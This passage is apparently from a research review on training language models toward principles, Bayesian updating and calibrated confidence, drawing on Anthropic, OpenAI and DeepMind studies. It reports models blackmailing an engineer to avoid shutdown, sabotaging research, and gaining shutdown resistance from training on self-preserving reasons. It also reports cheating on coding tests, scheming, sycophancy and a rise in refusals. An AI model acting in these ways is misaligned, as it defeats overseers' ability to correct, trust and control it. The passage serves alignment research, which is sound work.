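Reinforcement learning produced a similar split. Baines and colleagues trained another Gemma model on cases where the Charter and profit favored the same choice. With supervised fine-tuning, the model that had read the Charter documents followed the Charter about 34 points more often than a control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was about 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then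 picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

A Google DeepMind team had the same difficulty when it tried Li and colleagues' method on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the team's informal research update, reports that its early midtrained models could list the desired traits well before they reliably showed them in conversation. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved results on all four tests of conduct, while midtraining improved results on most of them. Midtraining also took many weeks of failed attempts, some of which severely damaged the model's general abilities.

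Morewedge and colleagues found a similar gap in people who watched their video about biases. A model's ability to state a principle is also poor evidence that the model follows it.

Google DeepMind also found a case of over-correction. The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, and wrote examples in which it did. Each example was reasonable by itself, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" According to the team, a model that sees too many examples of the form "in situation X, do Y" can learn to do Y regardless of the situation. The examples need to include situations where Y would be wrong.

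This applies to principles as much as to case-by-case corrections, because the examples that teach a principle also tend to show it being applied. A model trained on a thousand conversations about demanding evidence could learn to demand evidence for everything. The document that worked best for the team explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them, although the team didn't test whether those explanations were responsible. The paper also recommends tests that last several turns, because a sycophantic model that changes its mind whenever the user voices a new opinion may look fine in a single exchange. It doesn't report a separate figure for that fault.

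### One sentence before each answer

Li and colleagues' documents contain millions of words, so it is hard to tell which parts affect the model. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, reduced the question to one sentence. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 150 elementary math problems with boxed final answers, then checked whether it boxed its answers to other questions, such as what to give someone as a present.

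After training on the examples alone, the model put its final answer in a box 10.3% of the time. In another version, every training response began with "I always put my final answer in" a box, and the rate was 94.5%. The model did not need to learn from the boxed answers themselves, since the rate was 97.4% when the researchers did not train it to imitate them.

A control makes this apparent success for stated principles harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has nothing to do with boxes, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. It boxed 44.5% with "I always put my full effort into every question" and between 21.5% and 24.7% with other irrelevant sentences. De la Fuente and Conmy have no firm explanation, but they suggest that the most effective irrelevant sentence may encourage the model to treat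 any question as a problem with a formatted answer.

The content of the sentence mattered, since no irrelevant sentence came close to 94.5%. But adding a sentence unrelated to the habit could account for up to about 60% of the improvement over examples alone. Any experiment that compares training with and without a principle could overstate the principle's effect in the same way unless it includes a version with irrelevant text. Li and colleagues' spec with subrules partly addresses this because it matches the length of the spec with reasons, but its extra text is also relevant.

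The trained model writes the boxing sentence at the start of its answer and then continues consistently with it. A similar model trained with the sentence in varying places boxed 95.6% of its answers, so the effect doesn't depend on the sentence coming first. The sentence works as a reminder that the model generates for itself, much like the revision step that helped models avoid stereotypes in Raj and colleagues' work, and it addresses the difficulty of recognizing when a rule applies. Although de la Fuente and Conmy call the sentence a reason, it states the habit without giving a reason for it.

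They came closer to using real reasons in two further experiments. In one, they trained a small model on advice that involved animals, such as whether to kill a harmless spider or move it outdoors. One set of responses recommended moving the spider partly because spiders may be able to suffer, and a matching set recommended it because it avoids mess. Training on the responses about suffering led to more concern for animals in new questions, including adversarial ones based on the premise that shrimp can't feel pain. The habit was reasonably selective, since the model didn't start bringing up animals when asked for help with code.

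In the other experiment, the responses argued that the model's own continued operation was worth preserving. The set with the most explicit reasons again had the strongest effect, producing the most resistance to being shut down. Reasons apparently strengthen whatever habit they support, good or bad. In both experiments, the comparison responses still contained practical reasons, so the results show that reasons naming the intended value have a stronger effect than reasons that don't, but not how either compares with giving no reasons.

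### Lost ability and later training

Li and colleagues didn't report whether their training damaged the models' other abilities, so de la Fuente and Conmy checked. The original Qwen3 32B correctly answered about 70% of a set of 198 difficult science questions. The version that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned on conversations alone answered 46% correctly, and the version also trained on the documents answered 57%.

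Part of the loss came from questions the models never finished answering. In one of de la Fuente and Conmy's own versions, the model gave a final answer about 71% of the time, compared with 98% for the original. But accuracy also fell on the questions it did finish.

The likely cause is that Claude wrote the training conversations, and imitating another model's reasoning seems to disrupt a model's own. When De la Fuente and Conmy mixed in 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests, about 23% of the training examples, accuracy was 69% and misconduct stayed at about 4%. When Claude answered the same requests instead, accuracy was only 39%. Patches carry the same risk, as when Gemini lost accuracy by imitating GPT-3.5's answers. The damage is therefore not evidence against teaching principles in particular. But a developer who has a stronger model write out good reasoning for a weaker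 one could make the weaker one reason worse.

When Qwen was trained on its own answers after the conversations about conduct, instead of on both together, its accuracy recovered but most of the misconduct returned.

De la Fuente and Conmy therefore tested how much of the improvement in conduct remains after further harmless training. They continued training the two models that Li and colleagues had released, one trained with the documents and one without, on ordinary requests. At the worst point, the model without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement, and the model with them had lost 39%. If the original training had reduced misconduct from 40% to 10%, these losses would raise it again to about 36% and 22%, respectively. De la Fuente and Conmy ran the experiment only once, and they consider the direction of the difference more reliable than its size.

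*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues in which additional fine-tuning quickly erased behavior learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behavior learned in pretraining was far more robust. Midtraining uses the same kind of text as pretraining, so its lessons may also last longer than those from fine-tuning. If so, the advantage comes from the training stage and the kind of text, and a developer could get some of it by describing a single fault, such as anchoring, in midtraining documents instead of correcting it later.

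De la Fuente and Conmy's test used only supervised fine-tuning for the further training. Developers commonly finish training with reinforcement learning, and when Baines and colleagues used that instead, the documents influenced the model's behavior much less.

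## Training models on Bayesian updating and calibrated confidence

A developer can also teach a norm of reasoning without writing it out. The developer calculates what an ideal reasoner would do in each training case, then trains the model to imitate it or rewards the model for coming close. Experiments with this method deal with reasoning itself, whereas those that vary written rules mostly measure conduct. The two norms they cover are revising beliefs by Bayes' rule and stating confidence that matches one's chance of being right.

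### Learning what a user wants

Suppose a booking assistant thinks a new customer is equally likely to care mostly about price or mostly about time. Given a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one, price-minded customers choose the cheap flight 80% of the time and time-minded customers choose it 30% of the time. If this customer chooses it, the probability that they are price-minded rises from 50% to

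0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%

The 50% is the prior and the 73% is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next choice. A second cheap flight would raise it to 88%, and a fast one would lower it to 43%.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models update their beliefs as Bayes' rule prescribes. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then learned which one the user wanted. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The user never stated preferences, so the model had to infer them from the choices. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both one round and five, barely above the 33% expected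 from guessing. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%.

The researchers then fine-tuned three models on conversations of this kind, in two versions. In one version the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other it recommended whatever the Bayesian program guessed, which was often wrong in the early rounds. They tested the models on flights and on two tasks absent from training, with these results after five rounds:

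| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
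| Qwen2.5 7B, Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The program's guesses teach better than the right answers, even when the guesses are wrong, because they depend only on the evidence so far and a model can learn to reproduce them. In the first round, the conversation contains no evidence about what the user wants, so a model trained on the right answer learns to produce something it had no way of knowing. Gupta and colleagues' answer-key target for resisting hints had the same weakness.

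This is an unusually clean comparison between a general norm and a set of right answers, because the conversations had the same format and only the assistant's recommendations differed. Training on the norm beat training on the right answers by 9 to 13 points on hotels and 3 to 12 points on shopping. The hotel task is similar to the flight task, with four features such as price and distance from downtown. The shopping task is less similar, with real product descriptions and users who want, for example, a machine-washable shirt in XL. Training directly on shopping conversations worked even better.

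*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary for Google Research by two of the researchers, suggests that models can internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference. The experiments support a narrower claim, because in all three tasks the model has to infer a user's preferences from a series of choices. None of the tasks involves weighing a witness's testimony or a medical test.

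The results with real users were also mixed. When 500 people chose flights, the untrained models did well from the start because people have predictable preferences, such as low prices, but these models didn't improve over the rounds. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did improve and consistently beat those trained on correct answers, but they beat the untrained models only in some model families. The training had treated all preferences as equally likely, which may have taught the models to drop a useful assumption that some preferences are more common than others.

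A model could also match the program's guesses without reasoning as the program does. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They inserted a different belief about the user's preferences into the activations of the two trained versions of Gemma and checked whether each model's recommendation changed exactly when it should under Bayes' rule. The version trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77%, while the one trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance.

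The second version also did not make full use of the beliefs encoded in its activations. When the researchers read out those beliefs and put them into the exact formula, agreement with the ideal program rose from 69% to 78%. For the Bayesian version, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that this version makes good use of its beliefs but is "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker". They tested it only on flights.

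### A reward for honest confidence

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that is guessing therefore loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and subtract a penalty based on the Brier score, which the forecasting tournaments also used. The reward is

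c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being correct is p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, it gets 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 90%, it gets 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of 0.27. Claiming certainty lowers the average to 0.20.

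A model that states its confidence honestly earns p² on average, which increases with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Not all calibration rewards have this property. With the penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model that way, its accuracy fell to zero.

A logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, can cause the same problem even when a correct answer earns a point. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, an honest answer scores −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong one scores zero. In a toy prediction task where the model could decline to guess, this penalty led it to decline almost every time. It caused no similar failure on ordinary questions, so the flaw doesn't always matter in practice.

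The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question came with several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, the researchers removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% but whose accuracy is 60% has an error of 0.30.

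| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training only for correctness made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, while training with the calibration reward roughly halved the calibration error on those questions. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, both trained models made up a name, but the model trained only for correctness gave its answer 100% confidence, while the one trained with the calibration reward gave 25%.

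Part of the improvement could come from the model learning to sound less sure about everything. Results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, suggest that this did happen. The untrained model was almost perfectly calibrated on these questions, with an error of 0.00, and training with the calibration reward raised the error to 0.30. Since the trained model got 91% of the questions right, overconfidence can explain at most 0.09 of that error. The rest must be underconfidence, which means the training over-corrected. Damani and colleagues point out that a uniformly confident model looks well calibrated on any easy dataset, so the original score may have been partly luck.

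But the model also got better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. On the six unfamiliar datasets, its discrimination rose from 0.54 to 0.68. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5. Lowering every confidence by the same amount leaves discrimination unchanged, so a uniform drop in confidence can't explain the rise.

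The calibration reward also lowered error more than prompting did. When the model trained only for correctness was prompted to analyze its uncertainty, its error on the other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.26 even without writing such an analysis.

When it attempted an unfamiliar question several times, the trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to incompatible answers. For a version trained on mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model. This extra step produced the best calibration on other subjects, but accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it. The model often reasoned its way to the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told it not to do this raised accuracy to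 49.8%.

### From one kind of question to another

Damani and colleagues' datasets cover different subjects, but the model always gives its confidence as a number after a short answer. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, also varied the form of the question. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B either to rate their confidence in one answer or to pick which of two questions the model was more likely to get right, two tasks that seem to require the same self-knowledge.

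To create targets, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often they agreed. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained the model to state this figure. The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions from these three sets, GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error fell from between 0.41 and 0.75 to between 0.04 and 0.08. On unfamiliar subjects the results were much weaker:

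| Calibration error of GPT-4.1 mini | No training | Stating confidence | Comparing questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Training on stated confidence helped in medicine and law but made calibration worse on questions about common misconceptions. Training on either stated confidence or comparisons did not reliably improve the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of one sense of how much they know. In this case, training on a seemingly general norm worked much like a correction for one answer format.

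Training on both tasks gave broader improvements, though not in every case. Llama became better at stating its confidence, but worse at comparing questions than when it had trained on comparisons alone. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar benefit from varied training data for simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's activations whether an answer was correct. A classifier fitted to one dataset mostly did little better than chance on others. Fitting it to three datasets raised its performance on new ones by 23 to 42 points in the instruction-trained models whose figures the paper reports individually.

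The training method matters too. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on confidence made the model less overconfident overall, lowering calibration error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.47 to 0.25. But the model became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with discrimination falling from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding reinforcement learning with a confidence reward made up for this loss, and the combination worked best.

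Even then, a stated confidence value may carry little information. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that after training with Damani and colleagues' reward, models still tended to give the same few values whether their answers were right or wrong. Damani and colleagues had found a wide spread of values in their model, so the result may depend on the model or the questions. More variety doesn't necessarily help. When Steyvers and colleagues added small random changes to their targets, GPT-4.1 mini used 81 different values on trivia questions instead of 12, with no measurable improvement in calibration or discrimination.

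*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a newer reward that also depends on how confidence compares across questions. A model trained with it could answer a larger share of questions than one trained with Damani and colleagues' reward for most levels of acceptable error, including on unfamiliar datasets.

### Effects on sycophancy and anchoring

Better calibration should reduce sycophancy, but only partly. It improves a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, but not its estimate of how likely the user is to be right, so a perfectly calibrated model could still trust users too much.

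*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested for a link in the opposite direction by training a model to be sycophantic and then measuring its calibration. If sycophancy and poor calibration had a strong common cause, calibration should have become clearly worse, but calibration error rose by only 0.006, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a benefit from calibration training, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

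There is better reason to expect training on Bayesian updating to reduce sycophancy, because Bayes' rule compares how likely the evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. *BASIL* (2025) trained models to give consistent probabilities whether a claim was presented in the abstract, as someone else's belief, or as the user's belief. Preference optimization reduced sycophancy overall, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it under one method of eliciting the model's estimates. But the training included users' beliefs, so sycophancy was one of the faults it targeted, not one held out to test generalization.

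Yang and Yeung came closer to testing a different fault, deference to prestige. After training Qwen2.5 7B to change its answer only when a source's stated reliability exceeded the model's own confidence, they gave it sources whose status conflicted with their record. With a senior expert who was right only half the time, the trained model kept its answer 85% of the time, compared with 44% before training. The model seems to defer less to prestige, but part of the improvement is probably a general reluctance to change its answer, because it also did so too rarely for an anonymous commenter who was right 90% of the time.

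Training a model to accept corrections backed by evidence can make sycophancy worse if the model isn't also trained to resist unsupported pressure. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to accept such corrections on mathematics questions, it accepted them 15.0 points more often but also gave in to unsupported pressure 11.7 points more often.

None of these experiments measured anchoring. A developer could easily do so by adding an irrelevant number to questions that ask for an estimate, then comparing how much the number shifts the answers of a model trained with the calibration reward and a model trained only for correctness.

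### Questions without an answer key

The calibration reward requires a question with a correct answer, and Qiu and colleagues' method requires a task simple enough for an exact Bayesian program. Much of what people ask a model, such as whether to change careers or how to interpret a poem, meets neither requirement. Shapira and colleagues note that even when Bayes' rule is a good standard for judging whether a model should change its mind, an ordinary conversation rarely shows how confident the model was at first or how reliable the source is.

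The best reply is that a model can learn the norm on problems where someone can calculate the right answer, then apply it where nobody can. Qiu and colleagues' shopping task is an example, because it would be hard to write a Bayesian program for so many possible preferences. But each round still had a right answer, and the model chose from a short list. Training can also use forecasting questions, whose answers can be checked later, so the same reward can be applied to many political and economic judgments.

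Steyvers and colleagues also trained models without the answer key, teaching each one to state how often its own sampled answers agreed. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but calibration error on new questions from the training subjects was 0.23 to 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 with the answer key. The sampled answers agreed with each other more often than they were right, so models trained to report that agreement were overconfident.

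Calibration transfers weakly between two ways of reporting confidence in short answers, so it may also transfer poorly to longer answers, where a model expresses doubt through words like "probably" and through which points it includes. One could test this by having experts check every claim in long pieces of medical or legal advice, then comparing how often hedged and unhedged claims are wrong. That would cover the factual parts of the advice, but there may never be an outcome that settles whether 70% was the right confidence for a judgment such as whether a risk is worth taking.

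## Evidence from AI developers' own training runs

AI companies can't train their models only on questions with an answer key, because people also ask about ethical dilemmas, medical worries and business plans. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to teach good judgment on such questions and measured how far the training transferred to new situations. Two of their studies found broad transfer and one found very little. Most of the tests concern conduct, such as whether a model will blackmail someone, but one study also rewarded honesty about evidence and uncertainty, so it is more relevant to reasoning habits.

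### Refusing to blackmail, with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged this behavior, and concluded that the main problem was a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the tests gave the model tools and a task. They think that a model not trained for such a situation treats it as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs do in fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

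In the researchers' tests, Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct averaged 22% across three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained directly against the misconduct. Claude wrote tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant did not choose the unethical option. Although this correction was large and well targeted, it lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%.

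They then kept the same kind of scenario and changed the responses. They generated the new responses with an extra instruction, for example to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted this instruction before training the model on the responses, which contained more active reasoning about ethics. The best instruction reduced misconduct to about 3%.

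| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like cases, bait refused (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like cases, bait refused with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same with more cases (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

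The drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence for teaching reasons, because the assistant refused the bait in both sets of conversations. But the instruction changed more than the reasoning. In a published example, the response written with it also planned to document the situation openly and object through proper channels. Such responses give the model an acceptable alternative, which could explain part of the improvement.

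### Three million tokens of advice

The advice conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant helps them think it through, were much less like the test. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defenses act without human approval. The assistant asks why an earlier automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the choice of threshold to the people responsible for the grid.

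The advice data worked about as well on the three scenarios as 28 times as much test-like data. Training on it also led to better results on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misbehavior. By contrast, training directly on test-like cases had reduced misconduct on the original scenarios but not on broader measures the researchers had kept out of training.

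The training data showed advice given to people in a chat, while the test had the model act alone with tools. This looks like far transfer, but the researchers made the data with the blackmail problem in mind, not to teach ethics in general. They told the model that generated the conversations that they were worried about an AI taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asked it for relevant principles from Anthropic's constitution.

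The responses mattered more than the topic. Claude drafted each user's request, edited it and answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution. Claude then reviewed the conversation against the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. Without this last step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Skipping the edit to the user's request raised misconduct only to about 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

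Kutasov and colleagues take these results as evidence that the reasons for an action matter more than the action itself. The rewriting could have helped in other ways, though, by making the answers clearer, more thorough or more consistent with one another. Having Claude rewrite each answer for clarity, without seeing the constitution, would have helped separate these effects.

Anthropic also trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios. The two models also differ in size and probably in much of their other training, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4. It still illustrates a practical danger of patching, which is that once a developer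 has trained a model on cases like those in a test, a good score is little evidence that the underlying fault is gone.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic still consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules). They object to using it against blackmail because they regard blackmail as a symptom of a broader failure. By the same logic, a developer might use direct training to correct a habit of choosing the first option on a list but look for a broader remedy for sycophancy. However, a developer often can't tell whether a fault is narrow or broad until it has tried direct training and tested whether the fix carries over to other situations.

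### Documents and stories about good behavior

Anthropic also trained base models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave in line with it. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, measured after only a generic round of training on conversations. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI character made its decisions, and the stories weren't about blackmail.

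Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from chat. The researchers turned each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it. Models that recalled more also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite the text. But even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself, so it hadn't fully adopted the description as its own view.

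The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make several versions of a smaller model more harmless. The version trained on the documents kept its advantage throughout, and a version also trained on high-quality conversations did well too. The researchers don't claim that any of this training would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

### Fifteen traits in one-twentieth of the training

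OpenAI obtained broad transfer by a different method. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded a model for showing fifteen traits, which they chose partly because scores on different alignment tests are weakly correlated across OpenAI's models. Three of the traits are close to principles of good reasoning:

- truthfulness, which means keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports
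- metacognitive transparency, which means showing one's assumptions, uncertainty and corrections
- universalizable fairness, which means applying standards that would still look fair if the people or sides were swapped

Others concern conduct, such as accepting human correction and avoiding irreversible risks.

A language model wrote the training conversations, each for one trait and one of twelve subject areas, along with criteria for a good reply. In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. Under the criteria, a good reply retracts the claim, invents no new citations, and separates the evidence on Crohn's disease from the evidence on ulcerative colitis.

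These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's standard mix made up the other 95%. A baseline model started from the same point and trained for as long on the standard mix alone. On new conversations about the same traits, the model trained with the added conversations scored higher than the baseline for truthfulness (0.54 vs. 0.37) and metacognitive transparency (0.47 vs. 0.32).

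The researchers then ran 53 tests that other teams, inside and outside OpenAI, had built for other purposes. The trained model did better on 44 of them, with 30 statistically significant improvements, and did significantly worse on three. Its average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. In a blog post about the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues list sycophancy among the faults that became less common. None of the fifteen traits is simply "don't agree with the user", so this is one of the few results in which a developer's training on general norms reduced a fault of reasoning. But a sycophancy score alone can't show whether the model still listens to users who are right.

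### From health to computer code

A broad set of training conversations could overlap with a broad set of tests. To check for this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with the 5% made up only of health conversations, graded for beneficial behavior, and tested it for faults outside health. Higher scores on these tests are better.

| Test | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
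| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Not deceiving users in written reasoning | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| General misalignment | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, and 14 of those improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on one test. The average improvement was 11.3 points. The improvement in the last row of the table was not statistically significant.

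The coding result is the most impressive. Training a model to be careful about medical claims made it more honest about failing to write a program. A model can pass the automatic checks on these coding tasks only by cheating, so nobody has to judge whether its answer sounds virtuous. In a rough reverse of the experiment, the researchers left health and science out of the trait conversations, and the model still improved on tests of medical advice.

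Another control used the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits significantly improved results on seven. The improvements therefore depended on the grading standard and not only on the conversations.

This complicates Anthropic's case for giving models reasons. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not first train the model on documents about the desired behavior, and the reward depended on whether each reply met its criteria. A general norm shaped the grading, but the model learned from individual cases, much as people do in what Perkins and Salomon call low-road transfer. Explanations may make transfer easier, but they don't seem to be necessary. The model could also have picked up some reasons indirectly, since it would often have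 to explain its caution to meet the criteria.

### More refusals and more caution

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the model trained on all the traits refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, refusals nearly doubled but stayed low, rising from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models only where neither had refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 11 points on average. But seven of those tests measured traits the model was trained on, and without them the average gain is about 6 points. The gain is close to zero on the tests for deception in written reasoning and for scheming (secretly working against one's instructions). Refusals probably explain most of the improvement on those two tests when refused answers are included.

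The improvement was also smaller on realistic requests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53. Artificial tests may exaggerate the benefit because they more often present the kind of difficult situation the training covered.

The trained model resisted harmful instructions better than the baseline without becoming less responsive to good ones, which many of the patches against sycophancy failed to achieve. When the researchers added a prompt telling the models to give bad medical guidance, the baseline's average score on health tests fell by 25 points, compared with 12 for the trained model. A prompt asking for careful, helpful guidance raised both scores by about 9 points. The test covered only a few prompts about health, and none of them required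 the model to weigh a user's evidence.

The training did not make the model less capable. Its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on a test of realistic software tasks.

### A negative result with 230,000 documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less transfer. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs behaving well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

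The documents came from Tice and colleagues, who had used them to reduce misaligned choices in small models. Each describes an AI in a situation, such as finding a security flaw in another AI's code, and explains what the AI did and why it rejected the alternative. The formats include news articles, research papers and film summaries.

On multiple-choice questions about such situations, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On varied conversational tests, the model trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on text about bad AIs did best on one test of concern for human well-being. On tasks that the models carried out with some independence, all three had indistinguishable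 average scores.

If training on documents about bad behavior helps as much as training on documents about good behavior, the models can't simply be imitating the AIs in the documents. OpenAI's midtraining researchers suggest that both sets may make ethical failures more salient to a model, so that it later learns good behavior more easily. In a similarly odd result from the earlier work, the small model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs chose misaligned actions less often after fine-tuning than one trained only on ordinary text.

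The result conflicts less with Anthropic's than the averages suggest, because training on documents improved behavior at both companies on the test they shared. That test, one of the conversational ones, was a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better on it than the model trained on documents about bad AIs, and both behaved substantially better than the model trained on neither set.

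### Why the results differ

Anthropic's own comparison suggests that teaching reasons helps, and Li and colleagues found in open models that reasons prevented the misuse of rules better than extra rules did. But a lack of reasons doesn't explain why OpenAI's results differed from Anthropic's, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI rejected the other option. The use of fiction doesn't explain the difference either, since 14 million tokens of fictional stories significantly reduced misconduct in another of Anthropic's experiments.

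The reasons may have been of different kinds. Anthropic's documents describe one character and its values as a connected whole, so a model can use them to work out how that character would act elsewhere. A model can infer less from thousands of separate AIs, each with a reason for one decision. This explanation is plausible, but neither company tested it.

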